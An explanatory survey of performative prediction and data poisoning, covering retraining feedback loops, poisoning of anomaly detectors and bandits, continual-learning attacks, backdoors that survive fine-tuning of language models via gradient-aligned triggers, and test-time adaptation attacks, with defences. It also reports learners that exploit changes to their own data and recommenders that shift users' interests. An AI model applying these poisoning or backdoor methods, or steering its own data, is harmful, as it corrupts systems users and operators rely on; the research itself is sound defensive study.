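| Retrainings | b = 0.5, δ = 0 | b = 1.5, δ = 0 | b = 1.5, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 8.125 | 1.37 |
| Limit | 2 | none | 2 |

Each round of retraining multiplies the old model's contribution by b/(1+δ). If this factor is below 1, old contributions shrink toward zero and the weight on f* approaches α/(1 + δ − b). If it is above 1, old contributions grow with each round.

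Regularization, the penalty on large predictions, normally keeps a model from fitting noise in a small sample. Here it would be needed even with unlimited data, because it shrinks each model's predictions before they feed back into the next round. The resulting predictions are in the right order but on the wrong scale. In the last column, people end up watching for 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4 times f*, and the model predicts only half of that. This error may not matter for a site that only ranks videos, but it does for a bank that sets interest rates from its predictions.

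Adding a penalty also changes which model counts as stable. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularization can eliminate the meaningful solutions of the original problem. In this example, the solution that is lost is a bad one. Without a penalty, b = 1.5 has a stable point at −2f*, since f* + 1.5 × (−2f*) is again −2f*. That model ranks the worst videos first, and retraining moves away from it unless it starts there.

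Hardt concludes that a weak but persistent signal can determine the result in the long run. If clicks are 90 per cent due to display position and 10 per cent due to quality, repeated retraining eventually settles on quality. With α = 0.1, b = 0.9 and no penalty, each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so removing nine-tenths of the initial error takes 22 rounds.

The correct ranking also depends on every item receiving the same feedback. Hardt gives a version of the formula in which b varies between items. For example, suppose two videos have qualities of 10 and 8, with α = 1 and no penalty. If the feedback is 0.5 for the first and 0.7 for the second, their predictions settle at 20 and 26.7, and the worse video stays ranked first.

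The same mathematics applies to language models trained partly on text from their predecessors. If each new training set is 90 per cent generated text and 10 per cent fresh human text, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by a tenth per round. If the developer instead keeps all the old text and adds new material in those proportions, the gap after t rounds shrinks roughly as t^(−0.1), so the total number of rounds must grow about a thousandfold to halve it. Both results assume unlimited data and a perfect fit in every round. In practice, a finite sample of generated text may miss rare material, so the next model is not trained on it.

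### A planted signal

Retraining strengthens whatever persists in the data, including something an attacker keeps putting there. The argument here is a derivation from Hardt's update rule, and not one of Hardt's own results. Suppose an attacker uses bots to add a fixed amount p to a video's average watch time in every round. The prediction then settles at

(αf* + p) / (1 + δ − b)

so the loop multiplies the planted signal by the same factor as the true one.

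If α = 0.1, b = 0.9 and there is no penalty, the factor is 10. Suppose video A has a quality of 10 minutes and video B has a quality of 8, and the predictions have settled at those values. If bots add 0.3 minutes to B's average, its prediction climbs towards (0.8 + 0.3) × 10 = 11 minutes and passes A's after 11 retrainings. In the end, the bots directly account for only 0.3 of B's 11 minutes, while 9.9 come from the site's own promotion of B, much of it from real people watching. The damage is therefore much larger than the fake data that a filter could find.

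The loop amplifies honest signals just as much. The attacker has an advantage because the bots only have to outweigh the small part of watch time that quality determines. Regularization doesn't correct the ranking. A penalty of δ = 0.1 halves the amplification factor, which puts A at 5 and B at 5.5.

The attacker has to keep the bots running, because once they stop, B's excess shrinks by a tenth per round and halves in about seven rounds. Hardt proved that the influence of the starting model fades in a similar way, even if the quality signal and the feedback change over time, as long as the feedback stays below 1 + δ. This fading helps a developer who inherits a poisoned model and has clean data from then on. But the version tested before release also gradually loses its influence on later versions.

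### Populations with memory

The distribution map assumes that people react to each model as though it were the first. In reality, loan applicants may have spent a year adjusting their finances to the bank's last model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new data depend on the previous data as well:

d(t) = Tr(d(t−1); θ(t))

Here d(t) is the distribution of data in round t, and the transition map Tr describes how the population moves. A stable result is now a model and a distribution that each leave the other unchanged. Retraining converges to such a pair if ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where ε limits how strongly the data respond to both the model and the earlier data. When β equals γ, this lowers the upper limit on ε from 1 to 1/2.

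Memory alone can keep retraining from settling. In one example, the outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the previous outcome and θ is the model's parameter. With ε = 0.6, retraining from 1 produces outcomes of 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and they keep growing. If people forgot the past, the outcome would be 1 + εθ, and the sequence would run 1, 1.6, 1.96, 2.18 and settle at 2.5.

A developer can wait for the population to settle before retraining, much as the batched algorithm of Arora and colleagues holds each action for several rounds. Brown and colleagues simulated this with 18,357 loan records and three groups of borrowers, who reacted to the current model, the previous one and the one before that. Waiting reduced the number of retrainings needed unless the borrowers reacted very strongly, but it always took longer overall. It also improved fairness only slightly. Over the first ten rounds,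 the quickest group to react received 2.37 per cent more favourable predictions than the slowest when the bank retrained every round, and 2.09 per cent more when it waited.

These guarantees are hard to apply to a real population. Brown and colleagues concede that there is no clear way to verify that people respond according to a fixed rule, let alone to measure how sensitive that rule is.

### Learners that gain by changing their own data

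Ordinary retraining doesn't exaggerate the coin forecast to make the coin more predictable, but some other learning methods learn strategies like this. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built small tests to find out which. In each test, the learner can do well either in the intended way or by changing its future data.

In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero if it isn't trying to influence later numbers. But a guess above 0.5 for one makes the other perfectly predictable in the next round. The second test is a prisoner's dilemma against the learner's own past. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point next round. The learner is set to value only the immediate reward, so it should always defect.

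Learners trained with ordinary gradient steps almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, a common tuning method that runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests, although the loss and the rewards were unchanged. Each learner was still trained only on immediate reward, but the selection favoured learners whose earlier actions had lowered their reward at the time and were now raising it.

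Failures also occurred when selection followed every step, so a longer time horizon can't explain them. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, and is receiving the benefit. Steady cooperators earn 0 per round and steady defectors earn −0.5, so cooperators look better at any moment. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, can make the same mistake without any selection. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

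Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Over 20 runs, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and drove away whole types of user sooner. Among learners with accuracy above 60 per cent, it caused more change than ordinary training at the same accuracy. The researchers had built the possibility of change into the simulation, so their finding is that selection made learners exploit it more. By the same logic, a company that tries several versions of a recommender and keeps the one with the best figures after a month is selecting partly for versions that change their users.

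The proposed remedy was context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that when one learner gives up reward, another benefits. It failed in the news simulation but brought behaviour in the small tests almost back to normal, except for up to 20 per cent cooperation in small populations with very frequent selection.

These tests compare training methods, so they are hard to apply to a finished language model. A tester could describe the game in a prompt, but a failure might then be due only to the prompt's wording. Fine-tuning the model on immediate reward inside the game would give clearer evidence.

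*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) presents a later test of whether a model's predictions are shifting its data. The test replaces the predictions for some cases with a fixed chequerboard pattern and reverses the pattern at regular intervals. If certain kinds of case become more or less common depending on which prediction they received, the predictions are probably the cause. The researchers tried this mainly on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, where longer intervals between reversals made the influence easier to detect. The false alarm rate ranged from 0 to 20 per cent. The method requires giving some people arbitrary predictions, which is fine for film recommendations but hard to justify for loans or medical treatment.

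## Moving an online learner a little at a time

A natural defence against bad data is to reject anything too unusual. Suppose the navigation app ignores every trip that differs from its current estimate by more than 10 minutes. The delivery firm's 60-minute trips then have no effect. But a van that takes 30 minutes stays within the limit and raises the estimate from 20 to 21, so the next van can take 31 minutes. The eleventh van brings the estimate to 31, past the point where the app diverts other drivers. The attack still works, but it takes eleven trips instead of three.

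### A detector that follows its data

Security software often includes an anomaly detector, a program that learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. A simple one keeps the mean of the data it has seen and accepts a new point if it lies within a distance R of that mean. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how fast an attacker can move the mean. The attacker knows the algorithm and its current state, and can add new points but can't alter old ones. The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular harmful input that is currently farther than R from the mean.

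The best move is to send a point exactly R from the current mean, in the direction of the harmful input. The detector accepts it, the mean shifts slightly, and the attacker places the next point at the new edge. If the detector weighs all its history equally and starts from n points, the first attack point moves the mean by about R/n, and each later one moves it a little less. After i attack points, the total is at most

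shift = R × ln(1 + i/n)

Nelson and Joseph had already shown in 2006 that the effort grows exponentially with the distance. But if each new point has a fixed weight of 1/n, every attack point moves the mean by the same amount, and

shift = R × i/n

For n = 1,000, the attacker needs roughly this many points:

| Shift | All history counts equally | Fixed weight of 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18R | 197 | 180 |
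| 1R | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2R | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3R | 19,086 | 3,000 |

A long memory makes the detector harder to move, but it also slows its response to legitimate changes in network traffic, which varies with the time of day and the programs people run. To keep adapting, the detector has to give new points some weight, and it gives the attacker's points the same weight as legitimate ones.

The two detectors hardly differ at short distances, which were the ones that mattered in Kloft and Laskov's case study. The study used 2,950 real web requests and 20 kinds of exploit (code that takes advantage of a known software flaw), all of which lay within 0.18R of the detector's boundary. In one test the detector had 250 training points and the attacker controlled all the new traffic. The attacker got every exploit through after replacing at most 35 per cent of those points, or fewer than 90 requests.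 This detector made room for each new point by discarding the most similar old one, which keeps the stored data varied but only halved the speed of the attack.

A long memory also helps only if the early data in it is clean. By the first formula, 300 attack points move a detector by 0.26R if it has already seen 1,000 normal points, but by 1.39R if it has seen only 100.

If all normal points lie within R of the original mean, an attacker who moves the mean by more than 2R makes the detector reject every normal point, so normal data can't move the mean back. But an operator would probably notice that all the normal traffic was setting off alarms. An attacker who needs to move the mean by only 0.18R is much more likely to stay hidden.

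### An attacker with part of the stream

Usually honest data keep arriving during the attack. Let ν be the attacker's share of the stream and D the shift so far, measured in multiples of R. With a fixed weight, each attack point pushes the mean forward by R/n, and each normal point pulls it back by DR/n on average. The two forces balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected shift never exceeds

D = ν / (1 − ν)

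An attacker who controls 5 per cent of the stream can move the mean by at most 0.053R, and one who controls 20 per cent can move it by at most 0.25R, however long the attack lasts. This is a much stronger guarantee than the logarithmic bound, which grows without limit.

It assumes that the detector goes on accepting all normal points. In reality, some of them fall outside the limit as the mean moves, and then they no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule. If the detector rejects more than a share α of normal points, the system restores a safe copy and stops updating. The limit on the expected shift becomes

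D = (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With ν at 5 per cent and α at 0.5 per cent, this is 0.058R, barely more than before.

For the 20 exploits, the theory predicted that an attacker would need between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic. Kloft and Laskov simulated the most demanding exploit, which succeeded with 16 per cent and failed with 14. Supplying that much traffic would be hard on a busy site, but not on one with a few hundred visitors a day. An attacker who only wants to end the learning can also try to trigger the emergency stop.

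### Poisoning as a control problem

An engineer who runs a chemical plant observes its state, chooses an input and predicts the next state. A poisoner can treat a learner in the same way, with the model as the state, the data as the input and the update rule as the law of motion. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, made this precise. At each step, their attacker sees the current model and the next honest data point, and may replace that point with another. The step then costs the attacker

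λ × (how far the model is from the attacker's goal) + (how much the attacker changed the data)

where λ sets the importance of the goal. The attacker tries to minimise the total over time, with later steps counting slightly less.

Against the running mean, the attacker's best single step is also the best step in the long run, but this stops being true once every change to the data adds to the attacker's cost. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues attacked a learner that tracked the centres of two clusters of numbers, at −1 and +1. Its estimates started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted them at −3 and +3. Each data point moved an estimate by at most a hundredth of the distance between the point and the estimate. A greedy attacker, who minimised the cost of each step separately, changed the data very little, because a big change added a large cost immediately but barely moved the model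 in that step. This attacker's total cost was 3,372, compared with 3,643 for no attack.

In model predictive control, an attacker predicts the next data from what has already arrived, plans a sequence of changes, makes only the first, and then plans again. An attacker who planned 100 steps ahead this way made large changes early to drive the estimates quickly towards the goal, then held them there with smaller changes. The total penalty, where lower is better for the attacker, was 1,265. It would have been 1,256 for a hypothetical attacker who knew all the future data, so not knowing the future made little difference.

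This kind of planning requires knowing the learner's update rule. Zhang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that doesn't need the rule's formula, and this attacker's cost was 1,267. In ten further tests on real datasets, the greedy attack never did much better than no attack, while the planner matched the all-knowing attacker in all seven tests where it could look 80 steps ahead. The targets were small models with no more than 30 input features, and the attacker could alter every data point, which few real attackers can do.

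Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied an earlier version of the problem, in which the attacker sees the whole stream in advance but can change only a limited number of points. A changed point affects the next model, which affects the one after it, so they computed the point's influence on a later model by multiplying the effects of all the updates in between. The best points to change depended on the learning rate, the size of the learner's steps. They were near the end of the stream if the rate was constant or fell slowly and the attacker cared only about the final model, but at the start if the rate fell quickly.

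Learners with quickly falling learning rates were also the most vulnerable overall, even though shrinking steps made the running mean harder to attack. The results differ because shrinking steps protect whatever the learner has already absorbed, and in these experiments the attacker was there from the first step. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest averaging recent models so that no small group of points decides the result, but they left testing this to others. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, later found that against a more realistic attacker, the success of common defences depends on how easy the original learning problem is.

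### Learners that choose between options

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees the reward only for the one it chose. Websites use such algorithms to pick news stories and advertisements. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who can alter each reward before the algorithm sees it. The attacker wants the algorithm to choose a particular option that isn't the best one.

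The attacker leaves the rewards of this target option alone. Whenever the algorithm picks something else, the attacker lowers that reward just enough to keep the option's average below the target's by a safety margin. Raising the target's rewards would also work, but the attacker would have to change the reward in almost every round. Lowering the others requires changes less and less often, because a good bandit algorithm tries options that look inferior only about log T times in T rounds. The total change to the rewards therefore also grows like log T. Going from 10,000 rounds to 10 million multiplies log T by only 1.75.

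Jun and colleagues tried this on two standard algorithms, with two options each:

- Epsilon-greedy usually takes the option with the best average so far and occasionally takes one at random. It chose the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 when nobody interfered.
- UCB adds a bonus to options it has rarely tried. It chose the target in all but 2 of 10 million rounds, compared with 156 without the attack.

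Later work made the attack more efficient and more general. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) reduces the total change an attacker must make to the rewards UCB sees to about √(log T), and proves that no attack can do much better. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) shows that an attacker can mislead any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T, using a total change that also grows more slowly than T. Low regret helps the attacker because an algorithm that reliably finds the option with the best rewards will also find the one that an attacker has made look best.

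The original attack needs a lot of access, since the attacker must see each choice and then rewrite the reward. It also sets no limit on how much the reward can change. Against UCB, one large reduction near the start made the better option look bad for a very long time, but a system that records clicks as 0 or 1 would reject a reward of −50.

Newer attacks work under tighter constraints. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025), the attacker adds fake records without changing the real ones, much like posting false reviews. The paper also cites a 2026 result by Zeng and colleagues, in which an attack succeeds even though the target's average reward is the lowest the scale allows, so no other option can be made to look worse. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) uses fake records with bounded rewards against algorithms that start with past data.

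Some bandit algorithms are designed to tolerate corrupted rewards. But according to *Practical Adversarial Attacks*, their guarantees usually assume a weaker attacker, who has to corrupt the rewards before seeing what the algorithm chose.

### Making a network forget

If a neural network learns one task after another, an attacker can also try to make it forget the earlier ones. Such networks tend to forget even without an attack. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) argues that ordinary training on a new task works like an attack on the old ones, because its updates tend to align with changes that increase error on the old tasks. One common remedy, also called regularization, estimates which weights mattered for earlier tasks and penalises changes to them.

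*BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack on networks protected in this way. The attacker has the network's current weights and the data for its next task, but doesn't have any of the old data or know which protection the developer uses. The attacker first reconstructs rough substitutes for the old training images by searching for inputs that the network confidently assigns to each old class. The attacker then adds noise to the new images, adjusted so that a network trained on them does as badly as possible on the reconstructed ones. The "cautious" version of the attack, unlike the "reckless" one, also tries to preserve accuracy on the new task in case the developer checks it.

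The main test split CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into ten tasks and poisoned the last. With elastic weight consolidation, a classic form of the penalty, the results were:

| Change to the last task's images | Average accuracy lost on old tasks (points) | Accuracy on the new task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 68.3 |
| Random noise | 12.2 | 57.5 |
| Cautious attack | 24.7 | 42.2 |
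| Reckless attack | 29.1 | 25.5 |

Using the real old images would hardly have helped the attacker, since forgetting was between 28 and 29 points with or without them. A stronger penalty reduced the damage only slightly and made the network worse at learning.

The noise in this table could change each pixel by up to 30 per cent of the full brightness range, which a person could easily see. With a limit of 10 per cent, the reckless attack lowered accuracy by 12.6 points, and random noise didn't lower it. The reckless attack also didn't always do more damage than random noise. With one of the five protection methods, the larger random noise lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 25.5 points and the reckless attack by only 21.6. Even the cautious attack lowered accuracy on the new task by 26 points, so a developer who knew what accuracy to expect would have had good reason to investigate.

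Later work covers a wider range of targets. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) offers a remedy for single-task poisoning in systems that keep no old examples. *Amnesia* (2026) attacks replay, which mixes old examples into new training to prevent forgetting. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) instead uses poison meant to stop a network from learning its later tasks. It tests six attacks on three continual-learning algorithms in 4,480 simulations, though still on small sets of handwritten digits and photographs.

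### Backdoors that survive later training

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a model. The model behaves normally until an input contains a certain trigger, such as a small patch in an image or an odd phrase in a text. Continual learning should help, because later training may overwrite the rule. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) found that three well-known backdoors in an image classifier stopped working after the classifier learned two or three new tasks.

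Guo and colleagues then built backdoors that persist as a network learns new tasks. Some of a network's neurons matter a great deal for an early task and hardly change afterwards. In one measurement, the weights of 200 such neurons changed by 0.05 on average over four further tasks, while those of 200 randomly chosen neurons changed by 0.36. They tied the trigger to the stable neurons, and the backdoor kept a high success rate across six continual-learning algorithms. However, the attacker needs more than the ability to supply data. In one version the attacker tampers with the training code, and in the other the attacker controls the whole training of one task.

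Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, did something similar with language models. Their attacker plants the backdoor before publishing a model, and honest users then download it and fine-tune it (train it further) on clean data. Whether the backdoor survives depends on how its gradient compares with that of the users' task. For a small training step of size η on clean data,

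change in backdoor loss ≈ −η × (g_clean · g_backdoor)

where the g's are the two gradients and the dot is their inner product. A low backdoor loss means that the trigger works. If the gradients point in similar directions, the inner product is positive, so each step that improves the honest task also strengthens the backdoor.

Cui and colleagues therefore search for trigger words that make the two gradients as similar as possible. They compare gradients only at the model's last layer to keep the search manageable. With an ordinary trigger, the similarity was 0.20 on a scale where 1 means identical directions, and fine-tuning on clean data cut the backdoor's success rate from 100 to 70 per cent. With an optimised trigger, the similarity was 0.60 and the success rate stayed at 100 per cent. Over several rounds of fine-tuning on different tasks, older backdoors lost 50 to 70 per cent of their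 effect, while the new one kept more than 99 per cent.

Techniques for preventing forgetting made the backdoor last longer because they preserve the model's existing behavior, including behavior nobody knows about. Cui and colleagues also let the users attempt a clean-up by first retraining the model on clean examples of the task that the backdoor targeted. The attacker had matched the gradient of these examples, which should otherwise have been the best data for removing the backdoor.

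## Classifiers that adapt to each batch of test inputs

An image classifier usually makes more mistakes on pictures that differ from its training data. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It labelled 93 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, but only 65 per cent of those with artificial fog and 19 per cent of those with distorted contrast. Test-time adaptation (TTA) adjusts a trained model to the unlabelled inputs it receives in use, and can recover much of the lost accuracy. After 40 batches of 200 similar images, a TTA method called TENT raised accuracy to 85 per cent in fog and 84 per cent with distorted contrast.

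A TTA model learns from the inputs it classifies, so an attacker can change it just by submitting images. Unlike many backdoor attacks, this doesn't require interfering with the model's original training.

### How one image changes the result for another

Many image networks contain batch-normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network within a standard range. For each number z, such a layer computes

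γ × (z − μ) / s + β

where μ and s are a mean and a standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. A frozen network uses values of μ and s saved from its training data. Test-time batch normalization recomputes both from the batch of images that the network is currently classifying. If fog lowers a certain number by the same amount in every image, the batch mean falls by that amount too, and subtracting it cancels the effect.

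Suppose one of these numbers is 1, 1, 3 and 3 across a batch of four images. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so with γ = 1 and β = 0 the layer's outputs are −1, −1, 1 and 1. If an attacker supplies the fourth image and makes its number 11, the mean rises to 4 and the standard deviation to about 4.12, so the outputs become −0.73, −0.73, −0.24 and 1.70. The third image hasn't changed, but its output has fallen from 1 to −0.24. Many networks then replace negative numbers with zero, which would erase this signal. If the layer had used a saved mean of 2 and standard deviation of 1, the third output would have stayed at 1.

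The other common adjustment changes γ and β. TENT measures how unsure the model is by the entropy of its predictions,

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the probability that the model gives to class k. A prediction of 60 per cent dog and 40 per cent cat has an entropy of 0.67, while 90 per cent dog and 10 per cent cat has an entropy of 0.33. TENT takes a gradient step on γ and β that lowers the average entropy of the batch. This often helps, but it makes the model more confident in its current answers whether or not they are right. Pseudo-labelling has the same weakness, because it treats the model's own most likely class as the true label and trains on it. RPL, short for robust pseudo-labelling, uses a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels.

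TENT computes a new μ and s for each batch, so a malicious image can affect only the images in its own batch through these values. But changes to γ and β carry over to later batches.

### An attacker who can see the whole batch

In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who knows the model's current weights and can read everyone else's images in the batch, as a malicious insider might. The attacker can't alter those images but can add a few others. The added images shift the batch statistics so that the model gives one particular image from another user a wrong label of the attacker's choice. The attacker doesn't need to know which TTA method the service uses, because the attack works through μ and s, which most methods for such networks recompute.

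On ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with artificial fog, blur and similar distortions, the attack succeeded in 92.8 to 99.5 per cent of trials with 10 malicious images in a batch of 200, depending on which of six TTA methods the model used. CIFAR-10-C, the distorted version of CIFAR-10, was much harder to attack. With the same 5 per cent of the batch, the attack succeeded in only 23 to 26 per cent of trials, and the attacker needed 20 per cent of the batch to succeed more than 80 per cent of the time.

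The attacker can also try to cause errors across the whole batch. On ImageNet-C, controlling 10 per cent of the batch raised the error rate on other people's images from 48 to 79 per cent when the model used test-time batch normalization alone. An attacker who wants to stay hidden can also make the search account for keeping the other predictions accurate. On CIFAR-10-C, with control of 20 per cent of the batch, this attacker still succeeded in more than 75 per cent of trials and lowered accuracy on the other images by only about 2 points.

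### Poisoned streams and recovery

The attacker in the study by Cong and colleagues has much less access, and sees neither the model's weights nor its answers. This attacker knows which TTA method the service uses and has data similar to its training data. That is enough to train a substitute model and design images that harm it, in the hope that they will also harm the real one. Besides TENT and RPL, the researchers attacked two methods that can adapt to one image at a time:

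- TTT, a form of test-time training, makes the network work out whether an image is upright, upside down or on its side. This needs no labels, and it changes layers that the classifier also uses.
- DUA keeps running averages of the batch-normalization statistics and moves them a little with each new image.

Ten poisoned images cut the accuracy of a classifier using DUA from 76.2 to 41.8 per cent. DUA's settings help explain the drop. They give the first image a weight of about 10 per cent in the running average and gradually lower the weight of later images towards 0.5 per cent, so the first ten images together determine about 55 per cent of the statistics.

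TTT was also easy to attack. After 100 poisoned images, its accuracy on blurred pictures was 27 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for the frozen model. TENT and RPL were more resistant. Forty poisoned batches, or 8,000 images, lowered their accuracy on foggy pictures by 12.5 and 7.7 percentage points respectively.

No clean images arrived during these attacks. When about a fifth of TENT's batches were malicious, accuracy fell by 2.9 points on ordinary images and by 4.9 to 11.6 points on distorted ones.

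Clean data largely repaired the damage. After 500 clean blurred images, DUA's accuracy on blurred images was 66.6 per cent if they followed 50 poisoned images and 66.2 per cent if they followed 500. When 500 poisoned images followed 500 clean ones, accuracy ended at 44.4 per cent. At a weight of 0.5 per cent per image, 500 new images reduce the influence of all earlier images, clean or poisoned, to about 8 per cent. A long run of clean images therefore gives little protection against later poisoning. In one test of TTT, 5,000 clean images raised accuracy by 8.5 points, and 100 poisoned ones then lowered it by 22.6 points.

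The model may also recover too late. Cong and colleagues point out that even a temporary drop in performance can cause an accident, and researchers have proposed TTA for self-driving cars and medical diagnosis.

### Attackers with ordinary access

Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that the earlier studies may have exaggerated the danger. Customers of an online service normally can't read the model's current weights or each other's uploads. They also can't count on submitting all their poisoned inputs before anyone else uses the model, as the attacker does in the main tests by Cong and colleagues.

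Su and colleagues' attacker starts with the public version of the model and keeps a private copy up to date by training it on the service's answers to the attacker's own images. The attacker then sends poisoned batches in between those of other users. In the main tests, half of all the images were poisoned, and each pixel could change by up to 30 per cent of the brightness range. The table gives the error rate on other people's images, in per cent, for the most damaging of the attacks tested:

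| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, worst attack | ImageNet-C, no attack | ImageNet-C, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 43.8 | 43.8 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| TENT | 19.7 | 73.9 | 63.5 | 78.0 |
| SAR | 18.9 | 26.8 | 61.3 | 72.6 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 18.3 | 63.0 | 68.8 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 19.1 | 53.4 | 59.9 |

The newer methods were much more robust than TENT. SAR ignores images with very uncertain predictions, CoTTA averages the model over many updates, and ROID keeps mixing the original weights back in. On CIFAR-10-C, an attacker who controlled half the stream raised the errors of CoTTA and ROID by less than 3 points, but made TENT far worse than a frozen model. On ImageNet-C, every method made fewer errors under attack than the frozen model, so switching adaptation off would have increased errors further.

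Under these rules, Wu and colleagues' method raised TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C only from 19.7 to 26.0 per cent. But TENT remains a poor choice for a public service, because the new attack raised its error from 20.7 to 39.2 per cent with 10 per cent of the stream, while SAR's error rose by only about 1 point.

Su and colleagues measured average error, and their poisoned images arrived in separate batches. We can therefore learn little from their results about the danger to a particular image that shares a batch with the attacker's. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, tested that case with an attacker who has only the original model and doesn't know its current weights, the other users' images or the TTA method.

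The attacker chooses a trigger, as in a backdoor attack, but does not need to take part in training the model. Instead, the attacker adds images to the batch that shift its statistics, so that the model gives a chosen label to any image in the batch that carries the trigger. When the attacker supplied half of each batch, about 90 per cent of the images with the trigger received the chosen label. The success rate fell to about 60 per cent when the attacker's share varied randomly between 10 and 50 per cent, and to about 38 per cent when the share was mostly close to 10 per cent.

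A service that uses TTA has no true labels to check against, so its operator can only look for odd patterns in the predictions. Older targeted attacks are noticeable because they make one label suddenly common. This attack left the mix of labels almost normal, but an operator might still detect it by checking whether the model gives the same answer for an image and a slightly altered copy. The attack disturbed this agreement 72 to 80 per cent as much as one of the older attacks did.

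### Unfamiliar objects and shared models

Some TTA methods must also handle images that belong to none of the classes the model knows. *Research on the robustness of the open-world test-time training model* (2025) examines a method that compares each image with the centre of every known class and gives it a high score if it is far from all of them. The method then chooses the threshold that best divides the scores into two compact groups, familiar and unfamiliar. It also creates new centres for the unfamiliar images. The attack on this method needs only the labels that the model returns.

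On some datasets, clean images did not restore the model afterwards, whereas Cong and colleagues found that models recovered. The paper leaves this for further study. One possible reason is that a false centre stays in the method's store, while old data gradually lose influence on a running average.

Sharing updates between devices can spread the damage. In federated learning, each device trains its own copy of a model and sends the changes to a server, which averages them into a new shared model. In *FedPoisonTTP*, Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025) combined federated learning with TTA on ten devices, five of which were malicious and poisoned half of their images. With TENT and simple averaging, the honest devices' accuracy fell from 81.2 to 78.0 per cent on CIFAR-10-C and from 68.1 to 55.2 per cent on CIFAR-100-C. The latter was only about 2 points better than a frozen model. With TENT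 but no sharing, the honest devices lost at most 1.4 points.

CoTTA did worse than TENT here, losing 15 points on CIFAR-100-C. Iftee and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of weights that CoTTA updates. However, honest devices running CoTTA also lost 4.5 points when they shared nothing, which the attack can't have caused, so the attack probably doesn't explain all of the 15-point drop.

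Average accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100-C was lower with smaller batches, at 63.5 per cent with 200 images per batch and 47.0 per cent with 10. Iftee and colleagues argue that large batches dilute the poison, but half of each malicious batch was poisoned at every size. Small batches also give noisier statistics without any attack, and in this experiment batches of 10 meant 1,500 rounds of sharing, compared with 75 for batches of 200.

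### Defences and their cost

A service can mix the statistics saved from training with those of the current batch:

μ = τ × μ_saved + (1 − τ) × μ_batch

and likewise for the variance, the square of the standard deviation. In the four-image example, τ = 0.6 gives a mean of 2.8 and a variance of 7.4. The third image's output is then 0.07, compared with −0.24 with no mixing and 1 with no attack.

Wu and colleagues found that accuracy on distorted ImageNet pictures began to fall only when τ was above 0.6. (One sentence in their paper reverses the meaning of τ, but the formula and the results agree.) The attack mainly disturbed the later layers of the network, so they also tried using only saved statistics there. Doing this in 16 layers lowered accuracy by about 2 points. The best combination reduced the attack's success by about 50 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy, but an attacker with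 more images could still succeed.

Another option is to start from a model that has had adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples. When Wu and colleagues did this, the attack's success on ImageNet-C fell by about 80 per cent with 8 malicious images in the batch, but with 32 the attack still succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy on distorted images held up well in their tests. When Cong and colleagues used adversarial training with TTT, it blocked their attack but lowered accuracy and made each pass through the training data take about 13 times as long. Compressing the images, reducing the number of colours or resizing the images at random took less computation but didn't stop the attack.

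Medians are less sensitive to extreme values than means. The median of 1, 1, 3 and 11 is 2, just as it was before the attack. A method called MedBN uses medians for this reason, but Nguyen and Nguyen's attack still succeeded against it about 80 per cent of the time. Their attacker supplied half of each batch, which is enough to move the median without extreme values.

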